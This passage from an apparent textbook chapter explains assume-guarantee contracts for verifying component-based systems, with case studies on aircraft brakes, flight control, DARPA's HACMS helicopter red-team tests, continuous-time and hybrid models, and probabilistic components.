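SPEEDS, the European project behind the algebra of contracts, started in 2006 with aircraft and car makers among its partners. Over the next ten years, several groups built tools that apply contracts to entire designs. Engineers use these tools in roughly the same way:

1. They write the system requirement as a contract for the whole system.
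2. They divide the system into components and write a contract for each.
3. The tool checks that the component contracts, together with the connections between components, imply the system's contract.
4. They divide large components further in the same way, and check each of the smallest ones against its own contract.

Step 3 needs only the contracts, so a team can discover that it has divided a requirement badly before sending the pieces to suppliers.

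### Checking a decomposition with OCRA

OCRA is a tool from the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento. Its contracts are formulas in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Cimatti and Tonetta (2014), in *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, explain how the tool turns step 3 into a list of implications. Suppose a system with contract (A, G) has n components with contracts (Aᵢ, Gᵢ), and let W be a formula that describes the wiring. OCRA checks that

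- W and all the implications "Aᵢ implies Gᵢ" together imply "A implies G";
- for each component, W, A and the other components' implications together imply that component's assumption.

The decomposition is correct exactly when all n + 1 checks pass. For each check, a solver looks for a history that satisfies the premises but not the conclusion. The original contracts for the two rooms would fail, because the solver would find the history in which both rooms stay 50 degrees too hot.

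Cimatti and Tonetta's example is an aircraft wheel brake, with a control unit that reads the pedal and a hydraulic system that moves the brake.

| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brake | the two pedal signals agree, and there is at most one fault | brake pressure changes within 10 time units of a pedal change |
| Control unit: timing | the same | within 5 time units of a pedal change, the unit issues a new command or stops reporting itself valid |
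| Control unit: validity | at most one fault | the unit always reports itself valid |
| Hydraulics | none | brake pressure changes within 5 time units of a new command |

The two delays add up to 10. The timing contract allows the control unit to declare itself invalid instead of issuing a command, and the validity contract closes this loophole.

The control unit contains two identical channels and a switch that selects the backup if the primary fails. Cimatti and Tonetta first defined the unit as valid when both channels were valid. OCRA returned a counterexample in which one fault in the backup made the unit invalid. The definition should have used "or" instead of "and", so that one valid channel was enough.

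OCRA also found a mistake in a version of the example that another group published in 2011. One of that version's contracts for the switch assumed that the primary channel always stays valid, which none of the other contracts guaranteed. Moving this condition into the guarantee ("if the primary stays valid, then ...") fixed the mistake. Exactly the same switches meet both versions of the contract, so nobody could have found the mistake by testing switches.

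Because these contracts involve real time and a continuously varying pressure, no algorithm can settle every such check. OCRA searched for counterexamples up to a fixed length and found none, which is weaker than a proof. OCRA can settle every check if time advances in steps and each variable has finitely many values.

### A wheel brake with 169 parts

A team from the same institute and Boeing then modelled a much larger braking system. It came from AIR6110, a 2011 document from the standards body SAE that describes the design of the brakes for an imaginary airliner with 300 to 350 passengers. AIR6110 develops four architectures in turn, and the team added a corrected version of the second. The largest have 169 component instances and 142 contracts.

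*Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) compared the contract method with two standard ways of checking the whole model at once. One stores sets of states as compact diagrams (BDDs), and the other, IC3, builds an inductive invariant piece by piece. Times are in seconds.

| Architecture | Contracts | Whole model, BDDs | Whole model, IC3 | With contracts |
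|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 121 | 38 | 57 | 1,428 |
| Second | 129 | 2,701 | 153 | 103 |
| Second, corrected | 129 | 3,070 | 153 | 34 |
| Third | 142 | 2,936 | 159 | 74 |
| Fourth | 142 | 3,430 | 159 | 31 |

Contracts were about five times faster than the better of the other two methods on the fourth architecture, but 37 times slower on the first, which is the smallest. On the first, checking that the contracts fit together took almost all of the time, and checking the components took only 6 seconds. The comparison leaves out the time people spent writing the contracts, which Bozzano and colleagues don't report.

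The more useful result was a flaw in the second architecture. The brake has an accumulator, a tank that stores hydraulic pressure for emergencies. It sits downstream of the valve that selects between the two hydraulic circuits, so a faulty accumulator can apply the brakes when nobody has pressed a pedal. AIR6110 reports this problem only for the third architecture. Its comparison of two control systems, which led from the second architecture to the third, therefore started from a flawed design. Checking the whole model gave the same results as the contracts, so the discovery was due at least partly to the formal model itself.

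The team also computed fault trees, which list the smallest combinations of faults that can break a requirement. In the fourth architecture, no single fault causes the loss of all braking, but six pairs of faults do. Of 3,150 such computations, 61 reached the 10-hour time limit. A version that used the contracts finished in a few minutes, but it can list combinations that aren't dangerous, because it lets a faulty component violate its contract in any way.

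To keep the model small, the team represented pressure as a whole number from 0 to 10, treated each wheel as either rolling or stopped, and gave the accumulator an infinite supply. These simplifications are reasonable for comparing architectures, but the model can't show whether a real accumulator would hold enough pressure to stop the aircraft.

### Contracts on architecture models

AGREE, a tool from the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota, checks contracts that engineers add to a model in AADL, a language for describing the hardware and software architecture of embedded systems. *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2012) uses McMillan's induction over time to handle components that depend on one another. AGREE may prove a component's assumption at a given step using the other components' guarantees from earlier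 steps, or from the same step if the components are ordered in a way that prevents circular reasoning.

The main example is a flight control system with two redundant guidance units. The autopilot must never command a sharp change in pitch, even when a component fails. Each component's contract is half a page to a page long, and a model checker verified this layer of the design in about 5 seconds.

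That proof relies on further assumptions. The two guidance units use a protocol to agree on which is in charge. It assumes at least one working unit and synchronous communication. To provide a working unit, the design duplicates the hardware and assumes that the copies are in different places. It provides synchronous communication through a scheme that assumes limits on message delays, and somebody has to show that the actual computers and network respect those limits. The first version of AGREE also treated all components as running in lockstep, and Cofer and colleagues warn that a successful check doesn't establish that a system is correct if its components don't run that way.

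In 2015, Rockwell Collins and the university applied AGREE to a larger case, a flight control system with four redundant computers for a simulated NASA airliner called the Transport Class Model. The team wrote the requirements for the software components as contracts in an AADL model and used those contracts to prove requirements of the system.

AGREE does not check that components satisfy the lowest-level contracts, so engineers have to verify the components separately. Liu, Backes and colleagues (2016), in *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification*, describe a tool that automatically translates each contract into a monitor in Simulink, the graphical language in which many avionics engineers design components. A Simulink model checker then tests the component against the monitor.

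Liu and colleagues tried this on a braking and steering unit whose specification came from earlier work on an accident. In May 1998 an Airbus A320 landing at Ibiza lost both its normal and its alternate brakes. The normal brakes failed because of a logic disagreement inside this unit, which has two channels, each with one part that computes the braking command and another that checks it. The earlier researchers had found that the two parts could disagree about whether the pilot had pressed a button, and had corrected the contracts. Liu and colleagues built Simulink models of both parts, and the checker found two mismatches with the contracts that their manual review had missed. One concerned the first time step and the other a setting that records whether a channel is active. After they corrected the models, all the properties passed.

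The translation can change what a contract means. AGREE's integers have no size limit, while Simulink's have 8, 16 or 32 bits. A guarantee that holds in AGREE may therefore fail in Simulink when a number becomes too large, as one did on Ariane 5. On a second system, a pump that delivers pain medication, some properties failed because the component designs didn't behave as expected, and others remained undecided after 20 minutes.

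### The autopilot that took two minutes

Kind 2, from the University of Iowa, checks contracts on programs in Lustre, a language in which every component computes its outputs from its inputs at each tick of a shared clock. It starts with the smallest components and works upwards, replacing each one with its contract when it checks the layer above. If a proof fails, Kind 2 can restore the component's full definition and try again. If the second attempt succeeds, the component was probably fine but its contract was too weak.

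Kind 2 contracts can also list *modes*, each of which pairs a situation with the behaviour required in it. The stopwatch's modes are resetting, running and stopped. Kind 2 checks that the modes cover every situation the component can reach, so it can reveal a case missing from the specification even if the component handles that case correctly.

*Contract-based Compositional Verification of Infinite-State Reactive Systems* (Tinelli, 2018) describes a test on the autopilot and mode logic of the Transport Class Model. Checking the whole subsystem at once had not succeeded after several hours, but checking it with contracts took less than two minutes. Some of the contracts replaced multiplications and divisions of variables, which are hard for solvers to handle, with simpler conditions.

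The two minutes don't include the time spent finding the contracts. Tinelli's group were not aviation experts and guessed most of the component contracts by trial and error. This is a better result than the AIR6110 comparison because the whole-system check failed outright here, but it doesn't show that contracts reduced the total work.

### Planning a space mission

A component can also be a task in a plan. A group that included Incer and engineers from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Pacti to explore early designs for a spacecraft's rendezvous with a small body such as an asteroid. Each task, such as recharging, observing or correcting course, has a contract, and the spacecraft's state at the end of one task is the input to the next.

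Suppose recharging adds 20 to 30 percentage points to the battery's charge, while observing requires a charge of at least 40% at the start and uses 10 to 15 points. For recharging followed by observing, the composed contract requires a charge of at least 20% at the start and guarantees at least 5 points more at the end. A planner can compare many sequences this way before anyone has designed the spacecraft in detail, but the accuracy of the results depends on early estimates of how much charge each task adds or uses.

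### The helicopter and the red team

The cases so far tested designs against models, but DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the verified vehicles from its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) project against professional hackers. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe the project in *The HACMS program*. Two of the three worked at DARPA, so this is the sponsor's account. One group of researchers, the Air Team, worked on a small open-source quadcopter and then transferred the methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

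The red team first spent six weeks with the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

In the first of three 18-month phases, the Air Team rewrote most of the quadcopter's software. They used a language that prevents errors such as writing past the end of an array, and a second language that describes how the software's tasks connect. The compiler for the second language produced both the connecting code and an AADL model, so the model that AGREE analysed had the same source as the program. The result had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and the team proved three things about it:

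- The software is memory-safe, which rules out a large class of attacks.
- It discards every message that is malformed or that lacks authentication.
- If a well-formed, authenticated message reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

The last of these is a liveness property and sets no deadline, so a quadcopter that landed an hour after being ordered to would still satisfy it. The red team then had six weeks and access to all the source code and design documents, but could not break in.

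Manufacturers can rarely replace all the software in a vehicle, so in the second phase the Air Team added unverified software. The quadcopter now had one computer for flying and another for its mission. The mission computer ran seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, which kept two partitions apart. One partition held the verified code that communicated with the ground, and the other ran Linux and a camera application. Boeing set up the helicopter in a similar way.

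This time the red team also received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. In a separate flight test, the helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

seL4 provides something like the frame condition in the contract for `withdraw`. Code in one partition cannot modify the other's memory, so the team could reason about the critical software without assuming anything about how Linux behaves. This is much stronger than a contract that trusts Linux to behave well. It was also expensive. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C and about 480,000 lines of proof, and the proof took 11 person-years, on top of two for designing and writing the kernel.

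In the third phase, the helicopter was given a verified *geofence*, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the vehicle inside a set area. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera with preinstalled malware could make the helicopter leave that area.

These results depend on the programme's assumptions that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle. The message proof starts when a message arrives, so it doesn't cover radio jamming. It also doesn't rule out attacks by someone who has stolen the operator's credentials, because that person's messages would be valid.

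Fisher and colleagues give an example of how such assumptions fail. In 2011, researchers reported 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware.

A six-week search that finds no way in doesn't prove that none exists, though six weeks had been enough to break into the original quadcopter. The tests also can't show how much contracts contributed, because AGREE was one of several tools, the isolation result rests mainly on seL4, and nobody built a version without contracts for comparison.

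### Fuel gauges and shared processors

Jonas Westman and Mattias Nyberg developed contracts for the Swedish truck maker Scania, where a single function often combines software with electrical and mechanical parts. One of their examples is a truck's fuel gauge. The safety requirement concerns the fuel in the tank, but the software that drives the gauge receives only a signal from a sensor. A contract limited to the software's own inputs and outputs can't refer to the fuel. Westman and Nyberg therefore let a component's guarantee refer to quantities elsewhere in the system, with assumptions about the parts in between.

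For example, suppose the gauge's error must be at most 5% of a full tank. If the sensor is accurate to within 3% and the software adds an error of at most 2%, the requirement holds. If the purchasing department switches to a sensor with an error of up to 4%, the total error can reach 6%. The software works as before, but its assumption about the sensor is now false, and engineers can use the contract to see which change caused the problem.

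Electrical and mechanical parts raise another difficulty, because their connections often can't be divided into inputs and outputs. When a battery drives a motor, both affect the voltage and current between them. Westman and Nyberg worked out conditions that still separate the responsibilities of a component from those of its environment, including when an outside firm develops the component.

Benveniste and a larger group studied a different automotive problem, scheduling software in AUTOSAR, a standard architecture that lets carmakers buy software components separately from the computers that run them. The group found that having components share a processor conflicts with subcontracting them independently.

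Suppose two suppliers each deliver a task that needs 6 milliseconds of processor time in every 10, and each guarantees a result within 10 milliseconds. Both tasks pass when the suppliers test them alone. Together on one processor, they need 12 milliseconds in every 10, so at least one will miss its deadline. Each contract relied on an unstated assumption that the processor was free, and neither supplier could have found the problem alone.

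The carmaker can write down the missing assumption by reserving a share of the processor for each supplier, say 5 milliseconds in every 10. The suppliers can then work separately again, and both will immediately find that their tasks are too slow. In a simple scheme, however, a task that finishes early wastes the rest of its reserved time.

### Who uses the tools

Liu and colleagues found faults in the component designs of both the braking unit and the infusion pump, but many of the other mistakes in these case studies were in the requirements, the contracts or the architecture. Bozzano and colleagues also found gaps in AIR6110 when they wrote it as a formal model. The document omits information that its writers considered background knowledge, which Bozzano and colleagues had to get from brake engineers. These findings support using contracts early, when correcting a requirement still takes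 little work. They also mean a team could get part of the benefit by writing its requirements precisely.

Evidence of routine industrial use is much weaker, and most of it comes from the people who built the tools. *AGREE tool demonstration* (Backes, 2016) counts 16 publications about uses of AGREE and mentions several DARPA projects under way at the time. Tinelli's 2018 slides list Rockwell Collins, General Electric and Peugeot among the users of Kind 2. Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta, in *OCRA*, report "very positive" feedback from an industrial partner who tried the tool on a satellite's guidance system. None of these sources gives the number of engineers or products involved, or any money saved. Tinelli's list also doesn't establish that any of those companies was using Kind 2 in production in 2025 or 2026.

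The measured results are checking times, errors found and the outcome of the red-team tests. Nobody in these cases measured the hours spent writing contracts, so it isn't possible to calculate whether a company would save money. Fisher and colleagues add that few people have the necessary training, citing a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide.

Part of the effort goes into keeping contracts and code consistent. On the infusion pump, handwritten monitors tended to lag behind changes to the contracts and often left out conditions about earlier time steps. Hatcliff (2022) describes a newer system, GUMBO, that copies contracts from an AADL model into the generated code, where a verifier can check the code the programmer adds against them.

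Aviation regulators also expect evidence that a verification tool can be trusted, which means extra work. Liu and colleagues had not yet taken their translator through that process, so they reviewed its output by hand against the original contracts.

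## Contracts for continuous physical models

The model of the airliner's wheel brakes represents hydraulic pressure as a whole number from 0 to 10. Real pressure varies continuously, and engineers usually describe it with a *differential equation*, which gives a quantity's rate of change at every moment. Many submodels of physical things use such equations. They are harder to combine because the usual proof for circular contracts is an induction over time steps, and continuous time has no next step. Each component also affects its neighbours immediately, not one step later.

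The two rooms have a continuous version. Let x′ be the rate at which x changes, and let k measure how strongly heat passes through the wall:

- x′ = −x + ky
- y′ = −y + kx

If one room stays at its set temperature, the other room's deviation decays to zero whatever k is. When both temperatures vary, adding the equations gives (x + y)′ = −(1 − k)(x + y), so the total deviation shrinks if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. If both rooms start 10 degrees too warm and k = 0.8, they are 8.2 degrees too warm after one unit of time and 1.4 after ten. With k = 1.2, they are 12.2 degrees too warm after one unit and 74 after ten.

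The old contracts still make sense. Each room assumes that its neighbour stays within 10 degrees and guarantees the same for itself. We check a room by looking at what happens when it reaches the limit. If x = 10 and y is at most 10, then x′ is at most −10 + 10k. With k = 0.8 this bound is −2, so the room is cooling and can't cross the limit. With k = 1.2 the bound is +2, so the room could be warming and the check fails. We still have to show that two rooms that each pass this check are safe together.

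### A loop with no first violation

*Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) gives an example where this last step fails. A component has input w and output x, starts at x = 0 and follows x′ = √w. Its contract assumes that w is always 0 and guarantees that x is always 0. The component meets the contract because x never changes when w is 0.

Connecting the output back to the input gives x′ = √x. One solution is x = 0 forever. Another is x = t²/4, whose rate of change and square root are both t/2. In this second solution, the guarantee holds at time 0 and fails at every later time. Jones, like Misra and Chandy, considers the first violation and shows that the assumption still held just before it. But the second solution has no first violation, because the guarantee has failed by time 0.01 but had already failed by 0.005, and so on.

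Saoud and colleagues therefore define two ways of meeting a contract:

- *Weakly:* if the assumption holds up to time t, so does the guarantee.
- *Strongly:* the output guarantee holds at the start, and if the assumption holds up to time t, the output guarantee holds a little longer, up to t + δ for some δ > 0.

Weak satisfaction is enough when the connections form no loops. If they do form loops, at least one component in every loop must strongly satisfy its contract, which the square-root component does not do.

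The extra time δ can be different at every moment, so repeated extensions may not cover all later times. If the extensions are half a second, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, they never add up to more than one second. The theorem therefore also requires that a guarantee that holds at every moment before t must hold at t. For a continuously varying x, "|x| ≤ 1" meets this condition but "|x| < 1" does not. A component that copies its input instantly shows why the condition is needed. With the limit |x| < 1, it meets its contract strongly, since a continuous signal that is strictly inside the limit stays inside for a moment longer. But if its output is connected to its input, x = t is a possible history, and it breaks the guarantee at t = 1.

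An engineer can get strong satisfaction by delaying a component's output by a fixed time, or by sampling it at intervals. If the output is continuous, leaving a margin between the component's guarantee and its neighbour's assumption also works. For example, if a room guarantees at most 9 degrees and its neighbour assumes at most 10, the temperature takes some time to rise from 9 to 10. *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) adds a test on the component's equation. Under mild conditions, a component strongly satisfies its contract if it would stay safe even with a small disturbance added.

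Many models need none of this. For contracts that only keep variables within fixed limits, Saoud and colleagues prove that weak satisfaction is enough if the equations are *Lipschitz*, meaning that a change in the state or the input changes the rate by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The rooms' equations are Lipschitz, so with k = 0.8 the check at the limit does prove that both rooms stay within 10 degrees. The square root is not Lipschitz, because raising w from 0 to 0.0001 raises √w to 0.01, a hundred times as much, and the ratio grows without bound for smaller increases from 0. This matters in practice because the standard formula for water draining from a tank contains a square root.

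### The small-gain condition

Control engineers used the *small-gain theorem* to analyze feedback loops long before they had contracts. Suppose a component's output never exceeds γ times its largest input plus a constant β. The number γ is the component's *gain*. By the theorem, if γ is less than 1, the output never exceeds β/(1 − γ) when it is connected to the input.

Saoud and colleagues derive this from a circular contract. If the input is at most a, the output is at most γa + β, so the guarantee implies the assumption when γa + β ≤ a. The smallest such a is β/(1 − γ). Their proof starts with a slightly larger a, which provides the margin needed for strong satisfaction, and then shrinks the margin to zero.

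Each room's deviation is at most its starting value plus k times its neighbour's largest deviation. If both deviations start at 10 degrees, then γ = k and β = 10. With k = 0.8, the bound is 10/0.2 = 50 degrees, which is correct but loose, since neither deviation ever exceeds 10 degrees. With k = 1.2, no positive a satisfies 1.2a + 10 ≤ a.

When two components have different gains, the product of the gains has to be less than 1. Suppose the first room receives 1.5 times the second room's deviation, and the second receives 0.5 times the first room's. The product is 0.75, and limits of 10 degrees for the first room and 6 for the second pass the check, because −10 + 1.5·6 and −6 + 0.5·10 are both −1.

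The condition also fails for some safe loops. Suppose warmth in the first room cools the second, perhaps through an air conditioner, so that y′ = −y − kx. Then (x² + y²)′ = −2(x² + y²) for every k, and the rooms always settle. But the gains are unchanged, so the small-gain test still fails at k = 1.2. A contract that limits only the size of a signal leaves out its sign, which is what makes this pair safe.

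### Contracts that linear programs can check

Saoud and colleagues leave open how to compute any of this for a large system. *Contract composition for dynamical control systems* (Sharf, Besselink and Johansson, 2024) provides algorithms, but for discrete time steps rather than continuous time. Its contracts are linear inequalities on a component's inputs and outputs over the last few steps. An assumption may depend on what the component did earlier. For example, a self-driving car can assume that a human driver won't change lanes while the two cars are side by side, without assuming it at other times.

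In a loop without delay, contracts can be impossible to satisfy together. For example, one component guarantees y = d + u + 1, where d is an outside disturbance, and the other guarantees u = y + 1. Substituting one into the other gives d = −2, so the guarantees together fix the value of the disturbance. But the first contract assumes that d is between −1 and 1, so no history satisfies both guarantees and the assumption. Sharf and colleagues prevent this by requiring every loop to contain a *strictly causal* link, where the guarantee on the output at one step doesn't depend on the input from the loop at the same step. Alur and Henzinger's ban on cycles of awaits has the same effect.

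The algorithm checks that n component contracts imply the system's contract by solving n + 1 linear programs, each of which maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (2020) uses induction and linear programming to check whether a single component satisfies its own contract.

The test case was a line of vehicles in which each follower had to stay at least 2 seconds behind the vehicle in front and drive no faster than 100 km/h. Each follower was split into two components, a physical part and a controller. The check took 32 seconds for 50 vehicles (98 components) and 289 seconds for 100 vehicles (198 components). The number of linear programs grows in proportion to the number of components, but the programs also get larger, so about twice the components took about nine times as long. Sharf and colleagues then swapped one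 controller for another that met the same contract, and in simulation both kept the required distance while the leader repeatedly braked hard. The contracts cover only the ends of the time steps, which were one second apart, and a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in that time.

*Composition of Behavioural Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Shali, van der Schaft and Besselink, 2023) works in continuous time but covers only linear equations. Its assumptions and guarantees are themselves linear systems, an approach introduced in *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2021). A contract can then assume that a supply voltage follows a sine wave of a certain frequency, whereas a contract based on limits could assume only that the voltage stays between two values. A related paper, *Series composition of simulation-based assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical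 systems* (2022), joins components in series, which avoids the problems that loops can cause.

### Systems that flow and jump

A room with a thermostat is a *hybrid system* because its temperature changes continuously but its heater switches on and off in instantaneous jumps. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud, 2024) extends strong satisfaction to hybrid systems. If the assumption has held so far, the output guarantee must still hold after the next jump, or for a little longer if no jump is due. The paper's theorem for feedback loops requires strong satisfaction and a guarantee that includes its own boundary, such as "at most 10".

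Any positive margin is enough for a continuous output, but an output that can jump by 2 degrees needs a margin of more than 2 degrees. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud leave the tools for checking such contracts to later work.

*Differential dynamic logic*, a descendant of Hoare's logic, is used to reason about *hybrid programs*, which combine assignments, choices and repetition with differential equations. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that the formula [α]P means P is true in every state that the hybrid program α can reach. "A implies [α]P" therefore works like a Hoare triple that covers both a machine and its physics.

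A controller fills a tank 10 metres deep. At least once a minute, it reads the level L and sets the inflow f, in metres per minute, to between 0 and 10 − L. The hybrid program repeats two steps. First the controller chooses f and sets a clock t to 0, and then the physics follows L′ = f and t′ = 1 for as long as t ≤ 1. The level can rise by at most 10 − L before the controller acts again, so L ≤ 10 is an invariant. For example, if L is 7, then f is at most 3, and the level is at most 10 when the controller next acts.

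The condition t ≤ 1 is a *domain constraint*. *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X* (2021) describes the rule that the equation can run for any duration as long as the constraint stays true. A badly chosen constraint can make a proof worthless. If a modeller wrote L ≤ 10 as the constraint, the tank would count as safe for any inflow, because the program would leave out every history in which it overflows.

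According to Kastenbaum and colleagues, researchers added components to this logic by giving hybrid programs a standard form and attaching contracts to it. In Müller and colleagues' 2016 version, a component is a continuous process with a controller that acts at separate moments. A sampled value stays constant until the next sample, so a loop through such a controller again has a next step, and ordinary induction applies. Two rooms that exchange heat continuously don't fit this form. *Parallel Composition and Modular Verification of Computer Controlled Systems* (2019) is also about combining components in this logic.

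The proof assistant KeYmaera X separately protects against unsound circular arguments. Its core represents an unfinished proof as a derived rule that lists the conclusion and the open subgoals. Such an argument leaves a subgoal that cannot be closed.

### Certified machines

The theories so far each have their own definitions and their own composition theorem. Capucci and Myers, in their paper of April 2026, look for one set of rules that covers many kinds of model. They start from a *Moore machine*, which has a set of states and two functions. The *view* v computes the output from the state, and the *update* u computes the next state from the state and the input. Let φ be true of the good states, α of the inputs that meet the assumption, and γ of the outputs that meet the guarantee. The machine is *certified* if two implications hold:

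- φ(s) and α(i) together imply φ(u(s, i));
- φ(s) implies γ(v(s)).

For the first room with time steps, φ and γ are both |x| ≤ 10 and α is |y| ≤ 10. The first implication follows from the earlier sum, which came to 9, and the second holds because the output is the state. The definition also excludes the instant link x = y, because a Moore machine's output cannot depend on its current input.

A *wiring diagram* shows how the components connect. Like a machine, it consists of two functions. One computes the system's output from the components' outputs, and the other computes each component's input from the components' outputs and the system's external input. Category theorists call such a pair a *lens*. A diagram is certified if it passes the same two checks as in Misra and Chandy's theorem, one for the components' assumptions and one for the system's guarantee.

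The composition rule is that certified machines joined by a certified diagram form a certified machine. The argument is short:

1. If every component is in a good state, every output meets its guarantee.
2. By the diagram's certificate, every input then meets its assumption.
3. So every component moves to another good state.

The result is also a certified machine, so a team can use it as a component in a larger diagram without looking inside it again.

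Another rule lets a certificate for a simplified model apply to a detailed one. It needs a map from detailed states to simplified ones under which the detailed model's behaviour matches the simplified model's. Suppose a detailed model of the first room has separate deviations p and q for the air near the window and near the door. At each step, p becomes 0.5q + 0.4y and q becomes 0.5p + 0.4y. Their average becomes half its old value plus 0.4y, just as x does in the simplified model. If the room's output is this average, the simplified model's certificate applies to the detailed model, and the average stays within 10 degrees.

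The certificate covers only the average of p and q in the detailed model. With p = 30 and q = −10, the average is 10, so this counts as a good state even though the air near the window is 30 degrees too warm. The rule also requires the simplified model to match the detailed one exactly, and most simplified physical models are only approximately right.

The category theory is useful mainly because one proof of these rules covers several kinds of machine. A modeller specifies what a "change of state" is, such as a single next state or a set of possible ones, and what makes a change good.

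### Lyapunov functions and slack

A system can stay within its limits without settling. With k = 1, two rooms that start 10 degrees too warm stay 10 degrees too warm forever, yet both still satisfy their contracts. To prove that a system settles, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a number computed from the state that is zero at the resting point, and positive and falling everywhere else. For one room with a neighbour at its set temperature, x² works, because (x²)′ = −2x², which we can check without solving the equation.

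A room whose neighbour keeps disturbing it may never settle, so an open component needs a weaker property. Eduardo Sontag introduced *input-to-state stability* in 1989. It means that the effect of the starting point fades, and the remaining deviation is bounded by an amount that depends on the size of the input. The first room has this property, because at time t

|x| ≤ |x(0)|·e^(−t) + k·(largest |y| so far).

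The corresponding Lyapunov function may rise, but only as fast as the input can push it. For x², the equation gives

(x²)′ = −2x² + 2kxy ≤ −x² + k²y²,

since 2kxy is never more than x² + k²y². The term −x² is the room's own recovery, and k²y² is the most that the neighbour can add.

Capucci and Myers turn this into a contract by replacing true-or-false conditions with numbers. The room's guarantee is now x², which measures how far its output is from rest, and its assumption is k²y², the disturbance it has to absorb. Their general construction for Moore machines doesn't cover differential equations, so they build this version separately, but the composition rule looks much the same. A wiring diagram is certified with *slack* κ if

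(outside assumption) + κ(sum of the guarantees) ≥ (sum of the components' assumptions).

Slack is the share of the components' recovery used to absorb the disturbances they cause one another. It adds up as a team composes more parts, and the final system is stable only if some recovery is left over.

For the two rooms, nothing comes from outside. The guarantees add up to x² + y², and the assumptions add up to k²(x² + y²), so the slack is multiplication by k². With k = 0.8 it takes 0.64 of the recovery, which leaves

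(x² + y²)′ ≤ −0.36(x² + y²),

so both rooms settle. The true rate is at least 0.4, so the contracts lose little here. With k = 1.2 the slack would be 1.44, more than all the recovery there is, and the certificate fails. The certificate works for every k below 1, so an engineer who measured 0.8 could have underestimated k by almost a fifth of its true value without endangering the proof.

The slack condition is stricter for loops than for chains. Suppose the first room heats the second with k = 1.2, but the second doesn't heat the first. Multiplying the first room's Lyapunov function by 10 reduces the slack to 1.44/10 = 0.144, and the certificate holds. In a loop this doesn't help, because the same scaling makes the first room's effect on the second ten times smaller in the certificate and the reverse effect ten times larger. The condition therefore rules out unsound loops in the same way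 as the small-gain theorem. Capucci and Myers also require rates of change to be Lipschitz in the input, which excludes x′ = √w.

Their paper, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency helped to fund, contains the algebra but no software. The theory covers properties of states, such as staying within a limit, and the stability of a resting point. They leave temporal properties, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", to future work, along with a fuller treatment of partially observed Markov models, in which the next state is random and the output reveals only part of the current state.

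*Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Saoud and Dimarogonas, 2025) extends continuous-time contracts to some temporal tasks. Its contracts are for groups of machines that affect one another's motion and have to complete tasks together, such as meeting at a point by a deadline. It uses a control engineering technique that keeps an error inside a band that narrows over time. A machine whose error stays inside the band until the deadline has completed its task, so the contract only has to guarantee the safety property that the error never leaves the band.

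## Probabilistic and learned components

The contracts so far guarantee that a property always holds. Many components can't meet such a contract. Radios lose messages, sensors occasionally fail, and a neural network that estimates distances from camera images will get some wrong for reasons nobody can list in advance. An engineer may still be able to show that such a component satisfies its contract with probability 0.99, but then has to work out what follows for the whole system.

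Suppose each of two parts satisfies its contract with probability 0.99. Both contracts hold with probability 0.99 if the parts always fail together, 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 if their failures are independent, and 0.98 if they never fail together. The last figure comes from the *union bound*, the rule that the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The bound holds however the failures are related, so it is safe to use for parts from different suppliers.

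The union bound becomes useless over many steps. If each of two parts fails with probability at most 0.001 at each step, the union bound on the chance of a failure is 0.002 for one step, 0.2 for 100 steps and 2 for 1,000 steps, though a probability can never exceed 1. If the failures are independent, the bound is 0.18 for 100 steps and 0.86 for 1,000. But if the only cause of failure is a defect that one system in 1,000 has from the start, the chance is 0.001 however long the system runs. The per-step bounds are the same in every case, so a useful bound on long runs requires knowing more about the failures or proving something about the whole run directly.

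A high probability of satisfying a contract can also be misleading, because a contract is an implication and holds whenever its assumption is false. For example, if 1% of trips are foggy, a camera that fails on every foggy trip satisfies the contract "if there is fog, the distance estimate is within 1 metre" with probability 0.99. Engineers usually want to know the probability that the guarantee holds when the assumption does, which is zero in this example.

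### Contracts with random inputs

Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, extend the pairs of sets from the algebra of contracts by attaching a probability distribution to some of the inputs that a component doesn't control. A component meets such a contract with level β if, with probability at least β, the random inputs take values for which the component satisfies the saturated guarantee, whatever the other inputs are. For example, a carmaker could tell a supplier how often a signal drops out and ask for a part that works in 90% of runs.

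If two components meet their contracts with levels β₁ and β₂, the composed system meets the composed contract with level β₁·β₂, provided that the contracts share no random inputs and neither component controls a random input of the other. The composed contract treats the two sets of random inputs as independent. For example, the rule doesn't apply if a camera's contract and a laser scanner's contract both list rain as a random input. But if the two contracts listed the rain under different names, the rule would treat the same rain as two independent inputs.

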